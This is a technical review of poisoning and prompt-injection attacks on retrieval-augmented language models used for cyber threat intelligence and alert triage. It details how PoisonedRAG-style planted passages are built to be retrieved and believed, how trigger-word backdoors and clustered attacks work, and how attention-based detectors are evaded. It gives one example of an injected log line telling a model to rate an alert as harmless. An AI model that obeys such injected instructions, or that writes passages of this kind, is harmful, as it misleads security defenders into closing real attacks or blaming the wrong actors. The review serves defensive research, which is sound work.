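# Poisoning and manipulation of retrieval-augmented threat-intelligence systems

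## How language models use retrieved threat intelligence, and where

Poisoning a threat-intelligence system means planting or altering documents that a language model will later retrieve, so that defenders get a wrong answer to a question the attacker has chosen. In these systems, a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text from patterns in its training data, answers questions using the results of a search over threat reports, vulnerability records and logs. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Write access to one of the retrieved documents can be enough to change an answer without breaking into the model, and many of those documents come from outside the organisation that relies on them.

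A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to alerts, may use a language model's answers to decide which alarm to close, which software flaw to patch first, or whom to blame for an intrusion.

### What threat intelligence consists of

Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is information that defenders use to protect networks, including details of attackers and their tools, methods and infrastructure. Its smallest unit is the indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack, such as a domain name, an IP address or the hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a malicious file. Software can match indicators automatically, but they go out of date quickly because an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

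Descriptions of attackers' behaviour, which analysts call tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), last longer. Analysts usually take the vocabulary from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal, and a technique is a way of reaching it. *LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) describes a research system loaded with a copy of ATT&CK that held 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques for enterprise networks alone, along with entries on 163 attack groups and 826 pieces of software. A survey of CTI teams by SANS (2025), a training and research organisation for security professionals, found that 86% use ATT&CK.

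The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier and a short record. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores, and vendors publish advisories that explain how to patch. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 48,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2025.

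Much of the rest is prose, including security companies' long reports on particular campaigns and individual enthusiasts' blog posts. Defenders also pool indicators on exchanges such as AlienVault OTX and MISP, and anyone can submit a suspicious file to VirusTotal. These sources often disagree even when everyone is honest. For example, one company uses the name "Fancy Bear" for the group that another calls "APT28", and some reports call the PlugX malware Korplug.

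The sources differ widely in who can write to them. MITRE's staff review what goes into ATT&CK, although they accept outside contributions and base entries on public reports. Authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, write CVE records. Any registered user can post indicators to OTX, and anyone can publish a blog post that looks like a threat report. In the 2025 SANS survey, 90% of CTI teams collected external data and 64% used internal sources, so most teams already depend on text they do not control.

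### One question through a retrieval system

A language model on its own answers from its training data, which stops at some date and may be wrong in detail. RAG adds a collection of documents, called the knowledge base. For each query, a retriever selects passages from the knowledge base, and the language model, called the generator, writes the answer from them. Alhuzali's prototype, RAGIntel, follows these steps in a fairly typical way.

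Before anyone submits a query, RAGIntel splits web pages from ATT&CK into passages of 2,000 characters, then splits those into pieces of 500, with a small overlap so that a sentence on the boundary is not lost. An embedding model turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors that lie close together. The system stores the vectors alongside the original text.

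When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector *q*, and the retriever looks for the passages whose vectors *p* lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two:

sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

A value near 1 means that the two texts' embeddings point in almost the same direction. RAGIntel also runs a keyword search, because exact names and identifiers matter in security and embeddings can fail to distinguish them. It merges the two result lists, removes duplicates, re-ranks the ten remaining passages and passes only the three highest-scoring ones to the generator. This is top-*k* retrieval with *k* = 3. The generator then answers using a prompt that contains those passages, the analyst's question and an instruction to act as a cybersecurity expert.

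In one of Alhuzali's test questions, the analyst's prompt contained a news report about an Iranian group that had attacked Israeli organisations in 2022 with custom downloaders, small programs that fetch further malware. The group's name was blanked out, and the model had to supply it. The retriever returned fragments of reference lists from ATT&CK pages. Some of the titles in them mentioned OilRig and APT34, two names for an Iranian group that fits the description. Others concerned a Chinese-linked operation against an African telecoms company and a campaign called GhostSecret. The model had to answer from these fragments and whatever it had learned in training.

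The similarity score in the example measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true, and an attacker can exploit this. Because the generator gets only three passages, one or two false ones can make up much of what it receives. The next section explains how an attacker writes text that gets retrieved. Alhuzali assumes in the threat model that the CTI records are accurate and complete, and names knowledge poisoning as a remaining risk, which MITRE's review of the catalogue reduces but does not remove.

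Other designs change the retrieval step. GraphRAG turns documents into a graph of entities and relations, such as a link from an attack group to the malware it uses, and retrieves from that graph. Agents, language models that call software tools over several steps, may skip the vector search and write their own queries to a log database. In each case, text from outside the model enters the prompt.

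### False facts, hidden instructions and altered models

An attacker with write access to a source can add false facts or instructions to it. A poisoned document contains a false fact, such as a report that credits an intrusion to the wrong group or an advisory that lists a vulnerable version as safe. The generator answers from the retrieved text, as designed, so it repeats the error. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in the data so that the model follows them as if they came from its operator. For example, a line injected into a log might instruct the model to rate an alert as harmless. A filter that looks for commands has some chance of catching that line, but it won't detect a forged advisory that contains only plausible, ordinary statements. Some attacks combine the two methods.

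Poisoning retrieved documents differs from tampering with the model itself, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or stored weights. Damage to the model persists whatever documents it later retrieves, whereas a poisoned document loses its effect once someone deletes it from the knowledge base. The term "data poisoning" can be confusing because machine-learning papers often use it for corrupted training data, while the attacks discussed here leave the model unchanged.

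Researchers also distinguish attacks by what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the target system's internals, such as the embedding model's parameters, while a black-box attack does not.

Two numbers recur in the experiments. The questions whose answers the attacker wants to change are the target queries, and the attack success rate is the share of them on which the attack works:

attack success rate = target queries on which the attack succeeds / all target queries

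Clean accuracy is the share of queries the attacker did not target that the poisoned system still answers correctly. A careful attacker wants the attack to succeed often while clean accuracy stays high, since a system that fails on everything soon draws attention.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a success. Some researchers count only the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, while others count any wrong answer. Suppose a system gets 25 of 100 target queries wrong before an attack, and the attack causes it to get another 45 wrong. Counting every wrong answer gives a success rate of 70%. Counting only the answers the attack changed gives 45%, or 60% if divided by the 75 queries the system originally answered correctly. Readers therefore need to know the error rate without an attack, which is high in threat intelligence.

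### The domains, and what depends on each answer

Research on language models in security grew quickly after 2023. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (Zhang, Bu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 300 works and found more than ten areas of use, including threat intelligence. Seven of these areas are relevant to retrieval.

In threat-report analysis, the most straightforward use, the model reads a long report and extracts the group responsible, the vulnerabilities it exploited and how it got in, often in a structured format that other tools can load. Technique labelling maps descriptions of behaviour to entries in ATT&CK. A SOC uses those labels to check whether its detection rules cover what a given group does, so a wrong label can leave an unnoticed gap in coverage.

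Threat hunting is the search for intruders who have not triggered an alert. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 30 tasks and builds a benchmark, CyberTeam, from 23 vulnerability databases and intelligence platforms. Seven of the tasks are designed to use RAG: identifying the attacker, extracting techniques, and all five response and mitigation tasks, which range from recommending a response plan to generating patch code. Tasks that score the severity of a flaw do not use it. Because the output of one task becomes the input of the next, a false attribution near the start can affect the choice of countermeasure at the end, even if the documents about countermeasures are sound.

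Alert triage is high-volume work. Enterprises face upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, and many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated, according to *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026). A first-line analyst closes or escalates each alert, and a closed alert may never be reviewed again. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built triage agents that start from one alert and query a SIEM, the central store in which an organisation collects and searches its logs. Some of the text in the retrieved records comes from the attacker. In their test data, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from web-server rules that fired on failed requests during the intruder's reconnaissance, and the intruder controlled the text of those requests.

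In incident response, the model summarises what happened and proposes steps to contain it. In vulnerability management, the task is to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first, and the right answer changes within days as exploits appear and vendors revise their advice. An advisory that was correct in spring can be harmful by summer, even if no one has tampered with it.

Intrusion detection for connected devices, such as sensors, building controls and industrial machines, is the least settled of the seven. In the research designs, a detector flags suspicious traffic, and a language model uses stored descriptions of attacks and devices to explain the alert and suggest a response. A later section discusses an attack on one such assistant. Many SOCs do not monitor these devices. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 16% of respondents' SOCs cover all their at-risk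 connected systems and another 29% cover some.

| Domain | Sources in the knowledge base or prompt | Who can write to them | Decision that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-report analysis | Vendor reports, blogs, news, shared indicators | Security companies; anyone with a website; registered users of open exchanges | Whom to hold responsible, which indicators to block |
| Technique labelling | ATT&CK entries, threat reports | MITRE's editors, with outside contributions; authors of the reports they cite | Which detection rules to write or repair |
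| Threat hunting | Vulnerability databases, intelligence platforms, vendor reports, internal logs | All of the above; intruders, through the traces they leave in logs | Where to search for an intruder, and when to stop |
| Alert triage | The alert, related alerts, host and network logs | The organisation's own systems; outsiders whose requests, file names or user names enter the logs | Close the alert or escalate it |
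| Incident response | Incident records, response plans, advisories | Internal staff; software vendors; intruders, through logs and files | Which machines to isolate, which accounts to disable |
| Vulnerability management | CVE and NVD records, vendor advisories, exploit archives | Authorised CVE issuers, vendors, people who submit exploits or bug reports | What to patch first, and how |
| Intrusion detection for connected devices | Descriptions of attacks and devices, network traffic | Whoever maintains the collection; authors of the public texts it copies; devices and intruders on the network | Whether traffic is an attack, and whether to cut off a device |

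The third column describes only the opportunity for manipulation. An open exchange may have vigilant moderators, and a private collection may import unchecked public text every night.

### Prototypes and tools in use

Most systems in the research literature have never been used to defend a real network. RAGIntel is 400 lines of Python that Alhuzali ran on a rented cloud notebook. CyberTeam is a benchmark. Tsegai and colleagues ran their agents on four days of recorded activity replayed through a SIEM. A few studies come from working SOCs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the design and deployment of an agentic assistant in a SOC where the researchers worked as analysts.

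Singh and colleagues (2025) provide the best record of what analysts ask language models for. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a single organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. According to a summary of the results in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about drafting and editing text. About 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. The analysts used the model to make sense of raw data but made the decisions themselves. At least in this organisation, an attacker who wanted to sway those decisions would have had to mislead a person who was still weighing the evidence.

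*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reporting and summarising threat intelligence, while a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. This division of work still leaves a risk, because a planted report would distort summaries of outside reports, and a person who makes decisions from a summary may never open the original.

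Survey figures suggest that models are becoming more involved in security decisions. SANS (2025) found in its AI survey that half of organisations used AI for security tasks, with 33% using it to investigate incidents and 26% to respond to them. A year later, Bromiley (2026) reported in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 78% used AI for security, with 47% using it for investigation and 39% for automated response. Part of this rise may come from the sample, since all 536 respondents in 2026 worked for organisations that already used AI or planned to. Only 27% of the organisations using AI called their deployment mature production, while 54% were still running pilots or had deployed tools they did not consider essential.

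Crowley found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The other 43% leave their use to individual analysts, often with no agreed way of checking the output. SANS's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) found that 45% of threat-intelligence programmes use AI, up from more than a third in 2025. They use it chiefly to summarise data and write reports.

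Bromiley's respondents most often reported using Microsoft Copilot (53%), followed by ChatGPT (42%) and Google's security products (37%), while 34% had custom in-house models. Product names don't show whether a tool retrieves documents, or from where. The SANS totals also include older machine learning unrelated to language models. The actual use of RAG in security work is therefore lower than these totals.

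How teams acquire their AI tools affects who could notice a poisoned source. In Crowley's survey, 38% used vendors' AI products without customising them, 31% customised existing tools and 20% built their own. A team that built its own knowledge base can list its contents, while one that bought a finished product generally has to trust the vendor's choice of sources.

### Errors with no attacker present

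Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) deliberately left attackers out of *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, arguing that there are "already big security problems without calling attackers into play". They objected to earlier tests in which models extracted facts with 83 to 89% precision from single sentences or paragraphs of 18 to 106 words, which are much shorter than real reports. They asked three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) to extract four items from each of 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words and covered campaigns by 86 attack groups.

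They measured precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the model finds. The ranges below cover the three models when prompted without worked examples.

| Item to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attack group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and starting date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| CVE identifiers | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
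| Attack vector (how the group got in) | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

About three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed were therefore wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of the relevant ones. This probably happened because long reports mention other groups, campaigns and vulnerabilities in passing, and the models picked these up too. Examples in the prompt helped with CVE identifiers but reduced accuracy on group names. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) mostly made the results worse, although it raised Gemini's combined score on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87.

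The models did far worse from memory. When given a group's name and description but no report, they identified between 6 and 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. This is the strongest argument for retrieval in this field. It also shows why retrieved text has so much influence, because the models have little knowledge of such details to check a false document against.

Mezzi and colleagues also tested consistency by giving each model the same input ten times. Aggregate scores varied by at most 0.02 in extraction and 0.06 in answers from memory. The researchers call this a lack of consistency, but a spread of 0.02 is small. Their finding on confidence is more troubling. The probability that GPT-4o assigned to its answers differed from the share that were correct by an average of 0.13 to 0.28 in extraction, and fine-tuning raised the gap to 0.48 for campaigns. A pipeline that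 accepts every answer above a confidence threshold would therefore let many wrong answers through, and it could not rely on low confidence to expose a poisoned one.

These tests always put the right report in the prompt, but a retrieval system first has to find it. In Alhuzali's tests, the retrieved passages held 47% of the information needed to answer questions about attack techniques correctly, and 34% for questions about who was responsible. The final answers scored no higher than 0.19 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the reference answers were bare lists of technique codes and the metric counted each extra statement in the models' explanations as an error. Still, RAGIntel performed only about as well as the same kind of model without retrieval.

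Newer models do better on some tasks. In 2025 tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 linked activity to the correct attacker in 89% of cases and matched incidents to the right vulnerability in 65%. It scored 0.70 on recommending patches, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. Models trained specifically for security did not consistently score highest. Among general-purpose models, the most common cause of failure was conflict between sources. In one case, two feeds disagreed about an incident, and a security agent attributed it to two different criminal groups. An attacker can create the same kind of conflict deliberately by planting a document written to be believed over the other sources.

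The highest error rates come from alert triage. Tsegai and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1. The designs dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the alerts that belonged to a real attack. An agent that alternated between reasoning and searching dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its queries returned nothing, but 30.3% when at least one query found records. One design that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 of them but changed 79 from right to wrong.

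The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The design requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and alerts as the earlier designs, it missed 3.1% of attacks but sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the earlier designs. The error rate in triage evidently depends on the whole system, not just the model. However, all the alerts came from one recorded scenario, and nearly all the attack alerts were from two kinds of web scanning, so the 3.1% miss rate may not hold for quieter intrusions.

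Attack experiments need to be compared with how often the model makes the same errors without an attacker. If a study reports that an attacker got 50% of malicious alerts dismissed, the result is alarming if the model normally dismisses 3% of them, but nearly meaningless if it normally dismisses 50%. Experiments on summaries need the same comparison. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites an evaluation with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, which found that fully automatic incident summaries often left out critical details or introduced inaccuracies, while summaries that analysts wrote together with a model saved effort and read better.

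GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 are well behind the models on sale at the end of 2026, so their error rates are probably higher than a current model's would be in the same test. Practitioners still report many errors from their current tools. In Bromiley's survey, 65% said that AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, including 9% who counted more than 20 occasions, while 32% said it never had. The share reporting significant shortcomings in detection and response rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, though wider use may account for much of that increase. The survey did not ask respondents to distinguish ordinary errors from planted ones, and none of them could easily have done so.

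## How a planted document changes one answer and leaves the rest alone

A poisoned document changes an answer only if the retriever selects it for the target query and the generator then follows it instead of the genuine passages. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formulates these two conditions as a mathematical problem, and much of the later research starts from that formulation.

### The attacker's goals, knowledge and access

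In this model, the attacker picks *M* target queries and a false answer to each. A query might ask which group operates a certain piece of malware, and the false answer might name a rival group. For each query, the attacker can add *N* texts to the knowledge base, but cannot read its existing texts and cannot inspect or query the generator.

The attack has a black-box version, in which the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, and a white-box version, in which the attacker has the retriever's parameters. White-box access is realistic when a system uses a public embedding model. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) note in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that one such model, MiniLM, had been downloaded more than 300 million times by February 2025.

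Other researchers define black-box and white-box attackers differently. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who can query the whole RAG system and read its answers, and a white-box attacker as one who can inspect some or all of its internals, including the generator. It also separates attackers who know some of the stored documents or training data from those who don't, which gives four types. A SOC employee who can inspect both the model and the document store would be an "aware insider", the strongest type, while a stranger who can only submit queries would be an "unaware observer", the weakest. The black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG cannot submit queries but can write to the knowledge base, for instance by publishing a blog post that the system imports.

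The attacker has to guess the query, but not its exact wording. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, built poisoned texts around medical questions. After GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the texts still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time in most of their tests. Analysts' questions may be just as predictable, since many combine a stock phrase with the name of a group, a malware family or a CVE identifier.

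### The optimisation problem and its two conditions

Let *D* be the genuine knowledge base and *G* the set of poisoned texts. For a target query *Qᵢ*, let *E*(*Qᵢ*; *D* ∪ *G*) be the *k* passages that the retriever selects from the two combined. The attacker wants the generator's answer to match the chosen answer *Rᵢ* as often as possible:

maximise over *G*: (1/*M*) Σᵢ 1[ LLM(*Qᵢ*; *E*(*Qᵢ*; *D* ∪ *G*)) = *Rᵢ* ]

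The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. It has no term for clean accuracy, so an attacker who maximises it makes no effort to protect other answers. Those answers stay unchanged only because of how retrieval works.

Nobody can solve this problem directly without running the target's generator, which the attacker cannot reach. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions that each poisoned text *P* should meet for its query *Q* and chosen answer *R*:

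- Retrieval condition: *P* is among the *k* passages that the retriever selects for *Q*.
- Generation condition: a language model given *Q* and *P* alone answers *R*.

The generation condition assumes that a text which misleads a model on its own will probably still mislead it alongside other passages. This assumption becomes weaker as the prompt includes more genuine passages.

A text that meets only one condition has little effect. In tests by Zou and colleagues, texts that merely repeated the question were always retrieved but produced the chosen answer in only 2 to 6% of cases. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning as successful once any poisoned document enters the retrieved set, whatever the generator then writes. Under that definition, the repeated questions would have a 100% success rate, so such rates are not comparable with those that count how often the generator gives the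 chosen answer.

A later attack, *InceptionRAG* (2026), gets around the generation condition, one of the two conditions that Zou and colleagues call necessary. It uses pairs of passages that mislead the model only when it reasons from one to the other, so checking each passage separately for false answers would miss them.

### Building the text in two parts

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no false answer, while a persuasive false report may not resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, *P* = *S* ⊕ *I*, where ⊕ means placing one text after the other, *S* gets the combined text retrieved, and *I* contains the false claim.

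To produce *I*, the attacker has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the chosen wrong answer, then tests it by asking a model the target query with the passage as its only context. If the model doesn't give that answer, the attacker tries again, up to 50 times. On average, it took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts to produce a passage that worked. The attacker doesn't need to use the same model as the target system.

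In the black-box version, *S* is simply the target query. This needs no knowledge of the retriever, and a question makes no claim that could contradict *I*. In the white-box version, the attacker searches for the *S* that brings the combined text as close as possible to the query:

*S* = argmax over *S′* of Sim( *f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*S′* ⊕ *I*) )

Here *f*_Q and *f*_T are the retriever's embedding models for queries and texts. The search starts from the query and swaps words one at a time, using the model's gradients to predict which swaps will raise the score. Unrestricted swaps can produce odd wording. Allowing only synonyms keeps the text readable but takes longer. Access to the retriever's gradients brought little benefit, since the black-box version succeeded about as often.

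*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies the same kind of problem but allows only one poisoned text per query. This is harder because that text has to outweigh *k* − 1 genuine passages.

### Why repeating the query works

One might expect the false claim in *I* to pull the text's embedding away from the query. Xian and colleagues found that it mostly moves the embedding sideways. When a query *q* and an added text *p* have nearly perpendicular embeddings,

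*f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) + *v*, where *v* · *f*(*q*) ≈ 0

The dot product of the query with the combined text is then

*f*(*q*) · *f*(*q* ⊕ *p*) ≈ *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*) + *f*(*q*) · *v* ≈ *f*(*q*) · *f*(*q*)

The combined text scores about as high as the query would against itself. In measurements on two retrievers, the average angle between the shift and the query's embedding was between 92 and 99 degrees.

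The argument is weaker for cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the vectors. If *v* is as long as *f*(*q*), the cosine drops from 1 to 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. The poisoned text must still be closer to the query than the genuine passages are. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best genuine passages lay about 70 degrees from the query on average, so a poisoned text at 45 degrees would easily outrank them. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text, the average was between 41 and 53 degrees, so the same text might not outrank them. A retriever trained on security text might likewise make the attack harder. It would not remove the problem, though, because Xian and colleagues' poisoned texts usually reached the top two with both retrievers when ranked by dot product.

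### Why other queries keep their answers

A text close to one query is far from most other queries. Two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√*d*, which is about 0.04 for the 768 dimensions common in embedding models. The following example illustrates the effect with invented scores and an invented malware family, Ferrolatch.

A small knowledge base holds three genuine passages and two poisoned ones, and the retriever returns the top three passages for each query. The target query is about which group operates Ferrolatch, and the unrelated query is about which versions of a mail server need a patch.

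| Passage | Invented score, Ferrolatch query | Invented score, mail-server query |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine A: vendor report on Ferrolatch, with a note on how it entered | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Genuine B: monthly bulletin on malware and patches | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Genuine C: advisory on the mail server | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Poisoned 1: names the wrong group | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Poisoned 2: names the same wrong group | 0.85 | 0.17 |

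For the Ferrolatch query, the retriever selects Poisoned 1, Poisoned 2 and Genuine A. Two of the three passages name the wrong group, so the generator will probably repeat it. For the mail-server query, the retriever still selects C, B and A. The generator receives the same prompt as before the attack, so the poisoning doesn't affect this answer. An administrator who tested the system with a few ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

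Retrieval depends on rank, so a high score alone does not get a passage selected. Some embedding models give high scores even to unrelated texts. In tests by Ben-Tov and Sharif, toxic statements unrelated to the query had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.02 under MiniLM but 0.69 under E5. They did not reach the top ten under either model, because enough genuine passages scored higher.

Related queries are less protected. A question about Ferrolatch's servers, or about a family with a similar name, might also retrieve the poisoned passages. Zou and colleagues found that their poisoned texts changed at most 0.4% of the answers to 1,000 other questions, but these were general-knowledge questions chosen at random. Many threat-intelligence questions differ only by a name or a number, so an attack could change a larger share of other answers. A keyword search that requires the exact name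 would limit this.

### A word as a trigger

The attacks so far aim at a single question. In trigger-based poisoning, the attacker chooses a word, and any query that contains it is affected. Arzanipour and colleagues define a set of trigger words *T* = {*t*₁, …, *t*ₘ} and, within the set *Q* of all possible queries, the subset

*Q*_T = { *q* ∈ *Q* : some *t* ∈ *T* appears in *q* }

When a query *q* is in the target set *Q*_T, the retriever selects the poisoned passage *p* because *p* maximises the similarity sim(*E*(*p*), *E*(*q*)), where *E* is the embedding function. Retrieval proceeds normally for all other queries.

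Taken literally, this definition has the attacker fit the passage to each query after it arrives. In a real attack, the passage must be in place beforehand and must serve many different queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif solve this by collecting *n* sample queries on a theme, averaging their embeddings and writing a passage that points towards the average:

*p* = argmax over *p′* of [ (1/*n*) Σ *E*(*q*) ] · *E*(*p′*)

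This works if the queries are similar enough for their embeddings to lie close together. The passage must also stay out of the results when the trigger is absent, which is an explicit aim of *Phantom* (2024). One of its triggers was the name of the basketball player LeBron James.

The name of a threat actor could work the same way. A passage tied to "APT28" might surface whenever an analyst asked about that group's malware, targets or recent campaigns. Groups have several names, so the attacker would also need to put the aliases in *T* to reach analysts who write "Fancy Bear". A single passage cannot hold a convincing false answer to every such question. Phantom's goals are correspondingly broad, such as a biased opinion or a refusal to answer. A SOC would probably notice if an assistant refused every question about one group, but might not notice if it consistently played down the group's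 activity.

Researchers also call these attacks backdoors. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026) uses the same term for triggers that an attacker trains into the retriever or generator.

### Why it is hard to affect every query

An attacker might instead want to degrade the whole system. A single passage cannot do this, because it would have to lie close to queries that are far from one another. The attacker has to divide the queries into groups and write a passage for each. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general, so Ben-Tov and Sharif used a standard clustering method.

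Researchers optimised poisoned passages on 25,000 sample queries and tested them on about 7,000 others, with a collection of 8.8 million passages. When they added only one poisoned passage, it never reached the top ten results. When they added a hundred, at least one reached the top ten for between 5 and 20% of queries with most retrievers. When they added ten aimed at a single theme, at least one reached the top ten for more than half of the queries on that theme, averaged over eight themes, with six of the nine retrievers.

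Some retrievers make broad attacks easier. If a retriever scores passages by dot product, a passage with a very long vector can score highly for many queries. Cosine similarity removes this advantage. Models such as E5, which place even unrelated texts close together, also tended to be more vulnerable, probably because one passage can be close to more queries.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) treats targeted attacks as the most realistic threat when an adversary wants specific, high-value information. This fits threat intelligence, where an intruder benefits from one wrong answer about the current intrusion but gains little from a system everyone has stopped trusting.

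### Why new threats favour the attacker

To take *m* of the *k* places in the retrieved set, an attacker needs *m* passages that all score higher than the genuine passage ranked *k* − *m* + 1. In the invented example, where *k* is 3, a single planted passage only has to beat the third-best genuine passage, an advisory about something else that scores 0.22, while two planted passages must both beat the second-best, which scores 0.58.

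These thresholds are low because only one report deals mainly with Ferrolatch. Suppose that six months later there are eight good reports, with scores between 0.70 and 0.80. A false report that scores 0.65 and doesn't copy the query would have been retrieved at first, but no longer would be. The two poisoned passages in the table would still be retrieved, because they score 0.88 and 0.85. Having many genuine reports therefore keeps out ordinary false reports better than it keeps out text written to be retrieved.

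Ben-Tov and Sharif found this pattern when they promoted an invented phone brand. Ten plain copies of an advertisement never reached the top ten results for held-out queries about buying a phone, but ten optimised versions did for 76% of them. The iPhone appeared in the top ten about as often, with its keywords in about 115,000 passages.

The shortage also affects the generator. Suppose *k* is 10 and the attacker has planted five passages. For a well-documented threat, the other five passages contradict the false claim, but for a new one, perhaps only one does and the other four are irrelevant. The model's training data won't cover a new threat either.

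An intruder preparing an attack also knows some of the domains and file hashes that analysts will later look up, and can publish false information about them before any genuine report exists. Queries that use the malware's name are harder to target at first, because the intruder may not know what researchers will call it.

### Whether a controlling passage must stand out

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks are easier to detect than they look. If one passage in ten determines the answer against the other nine, it must influence the generator far more than they do. That imbalance should be measurable even if the passage reads normally.

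An attack's stealth can be measured with a game. A referee retrieves a clean set of passages for a query and then a corrupted set, in which the attacker has replaced up to a fraction *ε* of the passages. The defender receives both sets in random order and guesses which is corrupted. The defender's advantage is |Pr(correct guess) − ½|, and an attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient defender can do better than chance.

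The researchers' own defender uses attention weights, numbers inside a language model that roughly indicate how much each part of the input contributes to each word of the output. It measures the variance in the percentage of attention that each passage receives. In a hypothetical example with ten passages, the variance is 0 if each receives 10%, and 100 if one receives 40% and the other nine share the rest equally. The researchers' filter removes the passage with the most attention when the variance exceeds 26.2. The defender identified the corrupted set in 78% of successful attacks, compared with 50% for guessing.

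The game is easier than the real task, because a working system receives only one set of passages, with no clean copy for comparison. The argument also depends on assumptions that Choudhary and colleagues state. Poisoned passages must be a minority of those retrieved, the genuine passages must agree on the right answer, and at least two of them must support it. The attacker must be aiming for a particular answer, and the defender must be able to read attention weights, if necessary from a substitute model.

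Several of these assumptions often fail in threat intelligence. In a system that passes on three passages, such as Alhuzali's RAGIntel, two poisoned passages form a majority. In PoisonedRAG's default setting, the attacker plants five texts and the retriever selects five, so no genuine passage may be left to compare. Honest sources also disagree about attribution, so the assumption of consensus fails. On a new threat, the only genuine report might receive 40% of the attention, with nine irrelevant passages sharing the rest. The variance would again be 100, and the filter would remove the only correct source. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this danger when very few genuine passages contain the answer.

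A passage can strongly influence an answer and still be accurate. When a vendor withdraws a faulty patch, for example, a single new advisory should override several older documents. A generator that handles this correctly relies heavily on one passage, just as it does in a successful attack, so a filter based on influence could discard the update that a vulnerability team needs.

Attackers can also try to hide the imbalance. Choudhary and colleagues built attacks that lower the variance while still producing the false answer, and these succeeded in up to 35% of cases. The attacks required access to the model and the genuine passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per query, so the researchers concluded that they were impractical at scale. But an intruder who had that access and needed to change only one answer might accept three hours of computing.

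Later results weaken the practical case further. On a general question-answering collection protected by an attention-based filter, *InceptionRAG* reports a success rate of 72.3%, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. Its paired passages evaded the filter 90.4% of the time. The claim that control must leave some trace could still be true, because attention is only a rough measure of influence and a better one might reveal the pairs. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether such a trace can always be found with a feasible amount of computing. For now, the argument justifies checking systems that retrieve many independent sources on well-documented subjects, but it offers little protection in the first days of a new threat.

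### What the formulas leave out

No formula predicts the behaviour of the generator, written LLM(·) in the optimisation problem, so even when analysis shows that a passage will rank first, only an experiment can show what the generator does with it. Ben-Tov and Sharif demonstrated this with OpenWebUI, a real chat application, where planted passages reached the generator for 65% of 20 questions but changed the answer as intended for only 35%.

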